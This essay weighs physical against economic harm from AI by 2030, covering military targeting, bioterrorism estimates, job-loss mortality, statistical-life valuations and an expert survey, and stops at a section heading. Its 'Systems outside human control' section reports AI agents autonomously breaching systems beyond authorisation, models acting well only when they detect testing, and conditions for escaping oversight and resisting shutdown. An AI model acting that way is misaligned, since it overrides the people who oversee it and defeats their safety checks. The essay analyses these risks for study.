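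There is some evidence that AI has already caused physical harm on a large scale. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The army replied that it used the system only to cross-check intelligence and that human analysts identified the targets. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones whose software can follow a target by itself for the last part of a flight.

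It is very hard to work out how many of these deaths count as harm from AI. Without its targeting software, an army might bomb fewer people, or it might bomb less accurately and kill more civilians. But war is the one setting in which AI may already have contributed to thousands of deaths, and AI companies hardly mention it in their warnings about catastrophe.

AI might also help weaker forces acquire more powerful weapons. According to Elgan (2026), in *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI*, Anthropic's September report describes people in Yemen using the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to work on missiles, including one with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Elgan takes these people to be the Houthis, an armed group backed by Iran. The Houthis had long-range missiles well before these tools existed, and they still need fuel, engines and factories, so it isn't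 clear how much Claude Code helped.

The way military AI could cause millions of deaths is through nuclear weapons. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were coming, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. An AI system that analysed such warnings faster and reported higher confidence in its conclusions could make its operators less inclined to doubt it. Even a system that wasn't very capable could cause a catastrophe if people trusted it too much. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That helps, but people could still make the wrong decision if the information they relied on was wrong.

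### Systems outside human control

Bengio and colleagues say that a loss of control would depend on three conditions. An AI system would have to be able to escape oversight and resist attempts to stop it. It would also have to tend to use that ability harmfully, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it enough access to do damage.

In February 2026 they judged that existing systems showed early signs of the necessary abilities but not at a dangerous level. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) repeated this assessment in September and said AI would still have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it was doing, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

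The agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer showed more of these abilities than many people expected. ABC News reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cyberattacks that their models carried out on their own. Those companies had also removed safeguards for testing and given the models internet access, sometimes by accident. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't find out until September. The prime minister called the breach "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor.

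None of these intrusions is known to have injured anyone. They are evidence that AI agents can do unauthorised things skilfully, which partly meets the first two conditions. They provide much less evidence about whether an agent could keep running for months while companies and governments tried to shut it down. It would need computers, electricity and money, all of which people can cut off once they know what is happening.

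Safety tests don't settle the matter either, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave well only for that reason. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

An AI system that escaped control would still need some way to kill people, such as attacking a power grid or helping to make a virus. It would face most of the obstacles a human attacker faces, and would also need people or machines to do any physical work. But it would not face the most important obstacle, which is lack of motive. Biological attacks are rare largely because so few of the people who could carry one out want to, and that offers no protection from a system that harms people in pursuit of some other goal.

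### Deaths so far

The peacetime deaths most often attributed to AI have happened one or a few at a time. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. Eight American states sued the company in October 2026, alleging among other things that the chatbot had assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. By then OpenAI also faced more than a dozen private lawsuits, according to Tech Policy Press.

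These are allegations, and courts will have to decide whether the people would have died anyway. The number of lawsuits is also a bad measure of the total number of such deaths. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which came to more than a million people a week. If chatbots make even a tiny proportion of them more likely to die, the toll could be in the hundreds without any single disaster. But chatbots may also persuade some of them to get help, and the net effect could be to save lives.

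Cars raise the same difficulty. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and in 2024 American regulators identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers appeared to have misused Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. But the driverless-taxi company Waymo reports far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers cause. A fair count of deaths from AI would subtract any deaths it prevents.

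Bales points out that accidents could become worse even if AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. A tired doctor may give one patient the wrong dose, while a faulty system used by a thousand hospitals could repeat the same error in all of them. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. A doctor or pharmacist can usually still catch such mistakes, but that becomes less likely as hospitals let AI agents act without human approval.

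Outside war, the known deaths from AI probably number in the dozens or low hundreds, even if every allegation is true. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for a large epidemic was 100,000 deaths, and Righetti's central estimate for a successful attack is 2.5 million. A gradual rise in deaths from chatbot and car accidents would not reach either number by 2030, so harm on that scale would take a different kind of event.

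### What the lack of a disaster shows

Sceptics can fairly point out that AI hasn't yet caused a catastrophe. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that forecasts should start from base rates, meaning how often something has happened before, and that the base rate of human extinction is zero. This is sensible for most forecasts, but it can't tell us much about extinction, because nobody would be around to record a case. It works better for disasters short of extinction, since we would probably have seen a major one by now if AI caused them every year or two.

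The historical record can't show which of the probabilities that experts argue about is right. Suppose that nobody has deliberately started a deadly epidemic in the past fifty years. If the true risk were 0.15% a year, Righetti's estimate without further help from AI, the chance of that happening would be 93%. If the risk were 1.0% a year, the estimate with AI's help, the chance would still be about 61%. Most of those years also came before AI could help anyone start an epidemic, so they aren't evidence about the risk with AI's help.

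The record so far is more reassuring about hacking and accidents than about epidemics. The damage from hacking tends to increase with the number and skill of the attacks, so hospitals and power companies would probably suffer many moderately deadly attacks before a catastrophic one. Accidents follow the same pattern. Smaller disasters would give governments some warning, and the lack of moderately deadly attacks so far is a good sign. An epidemic may come without that warning because a virus spreads on its own. A single attacker who succeeds after others have failed could take the death toll from zero to millions, with no smaller deadly attacks first.

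### The sceptics' other arguments

Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that the media hype about existential risk was "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening". Other sceptics complained to ABC News in September that warnings of a society-wide attack are usually vague and hypothetical. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology replied that the next swarm of agents might respond to vague instructions by attacking hospitals instead of Hugging Face.

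The complaint about vagueness applies more to some scenarios than others. Researchers have broken down a biological attack into steps, tested people on several of them and made uncertain estimates for the rest. No one has done anything comparable for an AI takeover. Jackson's example of an attack on hospitals is plausible, but an attack like those so far would kill dozens of people, not millions. Peter Slattery of MIT, who takes the danger seriously, told ABC News that it was very uncertain whether AI could improve itself fast enough to escape human control.

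Some sceptics doubt that the technology is capable of such things. In The Week's *Does AI pose an existential risk* (2025), one expert argues that language models lack a reliable grasp of logic and facts and so cannot act as humans can. This is harder to believe now that hundreds of agents have organised a break-in by themselves. Even a system without humanlike understanding could carry out an attack if it works often enough, because attackers can keep trying.

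The same expert shares Mollick's worry that such talk distracts people from present harms. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie raise the same concern in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Even if such talk is a distraction, that has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is.

Even if Das is right about the hype, the risk could still be too large to ignore. An AI-assisted epidemic may be unlikely in any given year, but Righetti's estimate of 14,000 expected deaths a year is far more than all the deaths AI is known to have caused outside war.

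## Does one kind of harm lead to the other?

Losing a job can shorten a person's life, and an epidemic can put millions of people out of work. If such links are strong, people who assess economic and physical harm separately could rank them in the wrong order. The evidence that physical disasters damage economies is overwhelming, but it is less clear whether a bad economy causes more deaths than it prevents.

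### What job loss does to life expectancy

In the early 1980s, steelmakers and other manufacturers in Pennsylvania laid off many workers. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, used these layoffs to study how losing a steady job affects health. They followed about 21,600 men who had worked for the same employer from 1974 to 1979, and matched their earnings to records of deaths up to 2006. They counted a man as displaced if he left his employer between 1980 and 1986 and the firm's workforce the following year was at least 30% below its peak. About a third of the men met this definition.

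In the year after losing their jobs, displaced men were 50–100% more likely to die than similar men who had not lost theirs. The gap then shrank, but after twenty years it was still 10–15%. If it stays at that level, a man displaced at 40 can expect to live 1.0–1.5 fewer years. Men close to retirement lost much less, perhaps because they could soon draw a pension.

Firms may have dismissed their least healthy workers, which could explain the higher death rates. To check this, Sullivan and von Wachter compared all the men at firms with mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with similar men at stable firms. A firm's choice of whom to dismiss can't affect that comparison, and death rates still rose. The men who lost the most pay also had the largest increases in mortality. Lower pay could account for half to three quarters of the long-run effect, though something else, such as depression,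 might have reduced both pay and health.

Pennsylvania was in a severe recession, so the typical displaced worker may suffer less than workers there did. Studies in Europe, where people usually keep their health insurance when they lose a job, have had mixed results. Researchers found extra deaths for up to four years after workplace closures in Sweden, but none in Finland.

Job losses can also harm people who never lost a job themselves. Economists have studied this by comparing American areas whose factories faced much new foreign competition with areas whose factories faced little. Pierce and Schott (2020), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, found that after the United States changed its trade policy in 2000, fatal drug overdoses rose in counties exposed to Chinese imports relative to other counties, specifically among white people, as the job market worsened and more people claimed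 disability insurance. An earlier version (Pierce and Schott, 2016) found more suicides in these counties but fewer fatal heart attacks. Autor, Dorn and Hanson, in *When Work Disappears*, found that competition from imports raised men's deaths from drugs and alcohol, HIV/AIDS and homicide relative to women's.

Some of these causes of death are fairly rare, so an increase in them doesn't prove that more people died overall. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi (2026), in *Trading Goods for Lives*, counted deaths from all causes after NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. In an area with average exposure to Mexican competition, the yearly death rate was 0.68% higher over the next 15 years. About half of the extra deaths were among people aged 65 and over, few of whom had a job to lose. The economists suspect that some of these people had relied on money from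 children or grandchildren who were now out of work.

### Why fewer people die in recessions

In 2000 the economist Christopher Ruhm showed in an influential study that American death rates tended to fall when unemployment rose. He later found that the pattern had weakened, but it was strong in the recession of 2007–2009. In *Lives Versus Livelihoods*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2025) compared areas that the recession hit hard with areas it hit less. For every percentage point that local unemployment rose, the death rate fell by 0.5%. They estimate that a rise of 4.6 points, the increase in national unemployment, cuts deaths by 2.3% a year for at least ten years. Of the more than 300 experts they surveyed in 2023, half had expected the recession to raise mortality and only 27% had expected it to lower mortality.

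Cleaner air seems to be an important reason. Factories and traffic produce less pollution when they slow down, which could explain anywhere from a fifth to all of the fall in deaths. About three quarters of the people whose deaths the recession delayed were 65 or over. Most of them lost little income, but they still breathed the cleaner air.

Job loss can therefore kill some of the people it happens to while a recession saves more lives among everyone else. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people where 1,000 die each year, suppose 2,300 people lose their jobs in a recession. At the average rate for the Pennsylvanian men, about three more of them would die each year. But if deaths in the whole town fell by 2.3%, 23 fewer people would die, even counting those three.

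The kind of job also matters. In their trade study, Finkelstein and colleagues reexamined the 2007–2009 recession, separating manufacturing from other work. Deaths rose by 1.4% for each percentage-point fall in the share of adults employed in manufacturing, but fell by 1.1% for each percentage-point fall in the share employed in other work. Manufacturing accounted for 15% of the fall in employment in that recession, but more than 80% of the fall caused by competition from Mexico or China. The economists aren't sure why factory jobs are different. One possibility is that these jobs offered better pay and security than anything else the workers could find.

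If recessions save lives mainly through cleaner air, these figures don't show that job losses from AI would do the same. AI mostly threatens office work. An insurer that replaces its claims staff with AI keeps handling claims, and the data centres it relies on need more electricity. Displacement in a growing economy could therefore harm the people who lose their jobs without reducing deaths as a recession does.

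A crash in AI investment would be more like the 2007–2009 recession, because construction and manufacturing would slow. Even then, the comparison between areas can't detect harm that affects the whole country equally, such as stress from a collapse in share prices. Finkelstein and colleagues also cite a study of almost three dozen countries over 200 years that found small recessions are associated with fewer deaths but large ones with more.

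### Extra deaths per million displaced workers

Sullivan and von Wachter estimate that displacement added an average of about 1,200 deaths a year per million displaced men between 1980 and 2006. The estimate drops to about 600 when they include only men who had earnings in Pennsylvania every year from 1980 to 1986 and count only deaths from 1987 onwards. The number could be much higher just after a layoff. If 3 in 1,000 working-age people would normally die in a year and displacement doubles that rate, there are 3,000 extra deaths per million displaced workers that year.

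The table applies these rates to the 208,000 layoffs that companies have attributed to AI and to the 15 million displaced workers in Briggs's forecast.

| Workers displaced | Extra deaths a year at 600 per million | At 1,200 per million | At 3,000 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208,000 | 125 | 250 | 624 |
| 1 million | 600 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| 15 million | 9,000 | 18,000 | 45,000 |

These figures assume that people displaced by AI would be harmed as much as long-serving factory workers in a deep recession. Many would be younger and better educated, which usually makes recovery easier. The Pennsylvania study included no women, and it can't show what happens to graduates who never find a first job. The figures could be too low because the table leaves out relatives. *In Sickness and in Health*, by Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, found that job loss can affect a partner's health too. They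 could also be too high because the table leaves out any lives that cleaner air might save. With good health care and generous unemployment benefits, the true number could be close to zero.

Even so, job losses attributed to AI may already be causing about as many deaths as all the chatbot and car accidents linked to AI have caused so far. No death certificate would mention AI, and nobody could say which of the displaced workers who died would otherwise have lived.

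Mass job loss would still be very unlikely to kill a million people by 2030, which is Saeri and colleagues' threshold for a catastrophe. If 15 million people lost their jobs immediately and died at the highest rate in the table for four years, there would be 180,000 extra deaths, or 72,000 at the middle rate.

The middle estimate of 18,000 deaths a year is higher than the 14,000 that Righetti expects from bioterrorism if AI gives attackers a lot of help. But Righetti has already accounted for the small chance that an attack succeeds, whereas 18,000 is the estimate if AI displaces all 15 million people. If there were a 10% chance of that, the expected number of deaths would be 1,800 a year.

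Counting deaths only up to 2030 also leaves out most of the harm. If a million 40-year-olds each lost 1.0–1.5 years of life, together they would lose about as many years as 30,000 people who died at 40. Most would live well past 2030, so a near-term count would exclude their deaths.

### From lost jobs to unrest

Economic damage could also lead to physical harm through politics. In *Going to Extremes* (2016), Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average, for example from 10% to 13%. Governments lost seats, parliaments split into more parties, and strikes, riots and demonstrations became more common. Ordinary recessions didn't have the same effect on voting, and most of the effects of financial crises faded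 within ten years.

This suggests that an AI crash that brought down banks would do more political damage than one that mainly hurt shareholders. Slow job losses can change politics too. Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* reports that Chinese competition affected election results in the areas it hit. Finkelstein and colleagues cite research showing that areas exposed to NAFTA turned away from the Democratic Party.

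A change in how people vote does not necessarily lead to violence, however. The best-known case where violence followed is Germany, where the Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, during the Great Depression, and the later war killed tens of millions of people. But other democracies went through the Depression without becoming dictatorships, and the war began a decade after the crash.

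The evidence that unemployment itself makes people violent is mixed. Steven Raphael and Rudolf Winter-Ebmer's *Identifying the Effect of Unemployment on Crime* (2001) found that higher unemployment in American states clearly increased property crime, but the evidence that it increased violent crime was much weaker. Autor and colleagues' finding about homicide suggests that a lasting loss of men's jobs can do more harm than an ordinary recession.

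Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti found in 2004 that sudden falls in income made civil war in Africa much more likely. They used rainfall to isolate the effect of income, since a drought ruins harvests whether or not people are planning to fight. But in *Do Working Men Rebel?* (2011), Eli Berman and colleagues found fewer attacks on government and allied forces in areas of Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines with higher unemployment. One explanation they considered is that security measures such as checkpoints prevent attacks but also hurt the local economy.

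Civil war is much less likely when American office workers lose their jobs to AI than when farmers' harvests fail, because the office workers have unemployment benefits, savings and trust in the police. Riots are more plausible, but they kill far fewer people than an epidemic or a war.

Unemployment could matter more for bioterrorism, because a few attackers would be enough. In Righetti's model, almost nobody who could start an epidemic tries to, so mass unemployment could double the risk if it made even a few trained scientists angry enough to try. There is no evidence that job loss has this effect, and Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková (2003) found little direct connection between poverty and terrorism.

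A crash could also leave a country less prepared for a disaster. Kaiser Health News and the Associated Press reported in 2020 that American states and local governments had lost at least 38,000 public health jobs since the 2008 recession. When Covid-19 arrived, fewer people were left to trace contacts and run laboratories. Nobody knows how many deaths this caused, but losing these workers is a much more ordinary way for an economic crisis to kill people than revolution or war.

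### How an epidemic becomes a recession

The link from physical harm to economic harm is much easier to see. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. In January 2020 the IMF expected the world economy to grow by 3.3% that year, but it shrank by about 3%. That shortfall was more than $5 trillion, about four times the loss the IMF projects for 2028 in its worst case for an AI crash. The International Labour Organization estimated that the fall in working hours was equivalent to losing 255 million full-time jobs.

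Fear of infection caused much of the economic damage during the Covid-19 pandemic. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson's *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* used mobile phone records to compare American businesses on either side of county and state borders where lockdown rules differed. Visits to businesses fell by 60%, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that. Governments therefore couldn't have avoided most of the loss by keeping shops open.

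Righetti's central estimate for a successful biological attack is 2.5 million deaths, about a sixth of the Covid-19 total. If the lost output were also a sixth of Covid-19's, it would be about $900 billion in the first year, nine times Saeri and colleagues' financial threshold of $100 billion. The loss could be larger or smaller, because economic damage doesn't rise in proportion to deaths. The SARS outbreak of 2003 killed fewer than 800 people, yet one widely cited estimate put its cost at about $40 billion. People could be even more frightened if they knew that someone had released a virus on purpose and might do it again.

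The American economy recovered from Covid-19 quite quickly. Unemployment jumped from 3.5% to 14.8% in two months, but was back below 4% by the end of 2021. Huge government spending drove part of that recovery, and would be harder to repeat now.

### If institutions no longer need workers

Economic change could also put people in danger more slowly. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that even if no AI system ever rebels or escapes, people could lose control of their societies because companies and governments would gradually stop needing them.

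A government needs people to pay taxes, run its offices and serve in its army, so workers can resist it by striking and soldiers by refusing to fire on a crowd. If AI did most of the work, a government could raise money from the owners of AI systems and use machines to enforce its orders. People could still vote and protest, but officials would have less to lose by ignoring them. People would also lose influence in business, where a company that left decisions to AI could outcompete one that waited for human managers.

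Each change would make the others easier. Companies that earned more from AI would have more money to lobby for laws that suited them, and those laws would help them replace more people. AI-written news and entertainment could persuade people that nothing was wrong. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of review notes on the argument, points out that cultures have historically had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. That limit would disappear once human labour became obsolete.

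In Chin's flowchart of this process, AI displaces people from their jobs until they can no longer afford to survive. Deaths caused this way would still count as an effect of economic disruption. But people with less influence would also find it harder to stop a reckless war or insist on shutting down a dangerous AI system, and deaths from either would be direct physical harm. People might lose influence to other people rather than to AI. 80,000 Hours also warns that a small group could use AI to gain unprecedented power over everyone else.

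One objection is that people don't need to work to have influence. Pensioners produce little, yet they vote in large numbers and governments are careful not to upset them. This shows that political rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on the work of their children and grandchildren, so their example can't show what would happen if almost nobody worked.

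Kulveit and colleagues describe how each loss of influence leads to the next, but Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that these scenarios ignore resistance. Jedlička expects that people who saw they were losing their jobs and their say in public life would form movements, win elections and change the rules. Following a historian of military technology, Jedlička adds that inventors may make something possible, but people decide whether to use it.

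This is a good reason to doubt that societies would slide into powerlessness without noticing. It is less reassuring about violence, because resistance can be dangerous. Jedlička thinks the worst disruption might come from people's expectations of advanced AI, before the technology arrives. People who expect to become powerless might start a conflict that AI alone would not have caused, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. If so, physical harm could come earlier than in Kulveit and colleagues' account.

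Very little gradual disempowerment is likely by 2030, because governments would have to replace human labour on a scale far beyond the 5% of work that Acemoglu expects AI to take over in ten years. The main near-term danger is that governments give AI systems powers that later governments find hard to take back. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a reason to worry about mass displacement in the long run, but it adds little to the risk of physical harm before 2030.

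### What this does to the ranking

Counting these links makes physical catastrophes look worse than counting deaths alone. In the invented example at the start, the epidemic had a harm of 1,000 and needed a 1.6% chance to match the two economic dangers. If lost output raised its harm by half, to 1,500, a chance of about 1.1% would be enough. Counting that lost output as economic harm instead would make economic harm look larger, even though preventing the epidemic would prevent both the deaths and the lost output.

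The link from economic to physical harm would have to be very strong to make as much difference. Suppose the financial crash in the same example doubled the chance of the epidemic, from 0.5% to 1%. Since the crash has only a 20% chance of happening, this would add 1 unit of expected harm to the 10 that the crash already causes. Deaths among people who lost their jobs could add more, but the evidence suggests thousands a year, not millions.

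An AI crash could also delay the most dangerous abilities, because it would leave companies with less money to train new models, though they might cut spending on safety too. Rapid progress makes both harms more likely, so a government that prepared only for the one it ranked first could face both at once, with less tax revenue to pay for hospitals when it most needed them.

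## Can deaths and lost money be put on one scale?

Governments compare deaths with money whenever they decide how much to spend on safety. Suppose a transport department could install crash barriers for $5 million and expects them to save one life. It is treating a life as worth at least $5 million if it builds them, and less if it doesn't. The same approach can measure deaths and lost income from AI in the same unit. It works fairly well for small risks in rich countries but badly for the largest catastrophes.

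### The value of a statistical life

Economists compare deaths with money using the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. Suppose 10,000 workers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying at work this year, and each would give up $1,370 in pay to remove that risk. Together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that figure for 2024, and other federal agencies use broadly similar ones.

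Most of the evidence comes from wages. Economists compare pay in dangerous and safer jobs, allowing for differences in education, experience and industry, and treat the extra pay as the price of the extra danger. In 2013 the department averaged nine such studies and got $9.1 million in 2012 prices. It has since raised the figure in line with prices and incomes. Other researchers survey people about what they would pay for a small reduction in risk, or study what people spend on safer cars.

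The displaced worker described earlier, who earned $60,000 a year, lost about $84,000 in total. A million such workers would lose $84 billion, equivalent to about 6,100 deaths if each is valued at $13.7 million. Job loss also shortens lives, so counting only lost pay understates the harm. If workers displaced by AI died at the average rate among the displaced men in Pennsylvania, 1,200 extra deaths a year per million, the deaths would add about as much harm as the lost pay after five years.

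Which harm looks larger can also depend on the price put on each death. In October 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. That included $7.6 trillion in lost output and $4.4 trillion for 625,000 early deaths, which they valued at $7 million each. The Department of Transportation's figure for that year was $11.6 million, which would put the same deaths at about $7.3 trillion, almost as much as the lost output.

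### Objections to the price

Wages are an imperfect guide to what people think safety is worth. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, or may have no safer job to choose. People who take dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than others do. In its 2013 guidance, the department recognised the uncertainty and told analysts to test their results with values from $5.2 million to $12.9 million.

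The price also depends on income, because poor people can't pay as much for safety. In the 1990s, economists working for the United Nations climate panel caused an uproar by valuing a death in a rich country at least ten times as highly as one in a poor country. American agencies avoid the problem at home by using one figure for everybody. But an epidemic would cross borders, so its cost in dollars would depend heavily on whether an analyst used one price for the whole world.

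Age causes a similar problem. In 2003, after older people protested, the US Environmental Protection Agency dropped a method that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger adults. An epidemic that mostly killed old people would look much less serious if analysts counted lost years of life instead of deaths.

The lawyer Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman object in *Priceless* (2004) to putting a money value on deaths, because they argue that life and health are not goods for sale. Many people feel the same way, but a government that refuses to set a value still has to decide whether to pay for crash barriers. Stating the value at least lets other people see it and dispute it.

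The method covers only small risks, which is a more serious problem for this comparison. Someone who would accept $1,370 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would not accept $13.7 million for certain death. The sums also stop making sense when most of a population is in danger. If all 340 million Americans died, the loss at $13.7 million each would be about $4.7 quadrillion, which is more than 140 years of the country's output and more than anyone could pay to prevent the deaths. The price is therefore much more useful for comparing layoffs with attacks on hospitals than for comparing layoffs with human extinction.

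Counting only lost money can understate economic harm too. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann found in 1998 that unemployed Germans were much less satisfied with their lives than their loss of income could explain. A figure of $84,000 leaves out the loss of routine, status and purpose, so a fair comparison would have to put a price on those as well.

### Thresholds as exchange rates

Few people who write about AI catastrophes use the value of a statistical life. Surveys and laws usually set one threshold for deaths and another for money, and an event counts as catastrophic if it passes either. Dividing the money threshold by the death threshold gives an implied price for a life.

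Saeri and colleagues set their thresholds at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per life. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses 50 deaths or $100 billion, which implies $2 billion per life. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Those thresholds imply $20 million per person killed or seriously injured.

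New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, which implies a price of $10 million per casualty. Before the law took effect, legislators amended it to use California's thresholds. The table uses each price to convert the $84 billion that a million displaced workers would lose into casualties.

| Source | Thresholds | Implied price of a death | Deaths equivalent to $84 billion |
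|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 1 million deaths or $100 billion | $100,000 | 840,000 |
| US Department of Transportation | none | $13.7 million | 6,100 |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | $20 million | 4,200 |
| LEAP | 50 deaths or $100 billion | $2 billion | 42 |

These thresholds imply a price for a life, but nobody who chose them intended to set one. The laws use them to decide which dangers a developer has to plan for. Saeri and colleagues originally set their financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after six experts tried out the survey, because some risks already cost more than that every year and they wanted to exclude ordinary cybercrime.

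The spread still matters, because it determines which events people count. A cyberattack that killed 5,000 people and cost $5 billion would be a catastrophe under LEAP's definition and SB 53's, but not under Saeri and colleagues'. A slump that cost workers $150 billion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe for Saeri and colleagues but not under SB 53, because the only economic loss it counts is damage to property. Two surveys could therefore rank economic and physical harm in opposite orders even if the same people answered both with the same beliefs.

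### How the 272 experts rated the risks

The survey by Saeri and colleagues is the most thorough attempt so far to rate both kinds of harm on one scale. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds, see the others' anonymous answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

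The researchers recruited people by emailing experts from their own database, asking participants to suggest colleagues, using their professional networks and letting people nominate themselves. They invited 826 people through the first two routes, and 163 took part. Participants needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk or governance. They came from 37 countries, although 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. Only nine worked for a leading AI company.

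Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Eighty-four people claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 66 in inequality and unemployment. The experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they add cost-effective ones.

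The levels covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, damage to infrastructure, and loss of privacy or democracy. The table gives the top three levels for deaths and financial losses.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied price of a death at the lower limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 | $1 million–$100 million | $1 million |
| Severe | 100–1 million | $100 million–$10 billion | $1 million |
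| Catastrophic | more than 1 million | more than $100 billion | $100,000 |

The implied price per death varies within the survey. At the top of the severe level, a million deaths correspond to $10 billion, or only $10,000 each. An epidemic that killed 900,000 people and a fraud that cost $200 million would both be "severe", but at the Department of Transportation's price, the epidemic would be more than 60,000 times as bad.

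Experts had to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm by the highest level any one harm reached, according to instructions published by MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland. A cyberattack that cost $120 billion and killed 30 people would therefore be rated catastrophic because of its cost, although its death toll alone would be only substantial. The rule is sensible for spotting serious risks, but nobody can separate deaths from financial losses in the resulting ratings.

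The study's main ranking uses mean severity, on a scale from 1 for negligible harm to 5 for catastrophic harm. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm has a mean severity of 2.55.

Mean severity is a poor measure of expected harm because each level involves roughly a hundred times as much money as the one below. Suppose one risk is equally likely to be substantial or severe, while another is equally likely to be minor or catastrophic. Both have a mean of 3.5, but the second would do far more damage on average. The chance of a catastrophe is more informative for this comparison, though it ignores differences in size among catastrophes.

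### The results in both scenarios

The experts estimated that, under business as usual, dangerous capabilities had a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and weapons and cyberattacks had a 21.0% chance. "Dangerous capabilities" are AI abilities, such as hacking, deception or designing weapons, that could do mass harm through misuse, accident or the AI system's own goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack others.

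Saeri and colleagues show the business-as-usual figure for inequality and unemployment only in charts, but other results suggest a range. The figure with mitigation was 11%. Mitigation produced its largest falls, of eight to ten points, in other risks, so the figure without it was probably between 11% and 19%. Power centralisation, a related risk in which AI concentrates wealth and influence, fell by seven points. A figure for environmental harm reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site, implies a fall of five. A fall of five to seven points would put inequality and unemployment at 16–18% under business as usual.

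| Risk | Experts in the area | Business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | 11–19% (estimated) | 11% |

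The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts. With 66 experts, the interval for inequality and unemployment is probably about as wide as the one for power centralisation, which spans nearly 13 points, so it would overlap heavily with the interval for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts probably considered weapons more likely to cause a catastrophe, but the study isn't firm evidence of that. With mitigation, the gap between the two risks is one point, which is too small to support a conclusion.

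A different set of experts also rated each risk. Specialists may worry most about their own subject, so a gap between the ratings for weapons and unemployment could reflect who answered. One question avoided this problem by asking all 272 experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Inequality and unemployment was not in the top five. This is better evidence that AI specialists put physical harm first, although it measures their concern, not the size of the harm.

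The mitigation results could suggest that governments can reduce physical risks more easily than economic ones. The figure for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%. A difference is plausible because a developer can filter dangerous requests or protect a model from theft, but it can't redesign the labour market. One expert wrote that inequality was "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems".

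Saeri and colleagues qualify this conclusion. Risks with higher ratings had further to fall, and experts may have thought that some of the measures were already on the way. The survey also didn't specify any policies, so one expert might have imagined voluntary safety tests while another imagined strict laws. If the figure for inequality and unemployment started at 18%, its fall to 11% would be a drop of nearly two fifths, almost the same proportion as for weapons.

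### Does 21% mean a one-in-five chance of a million deaths?

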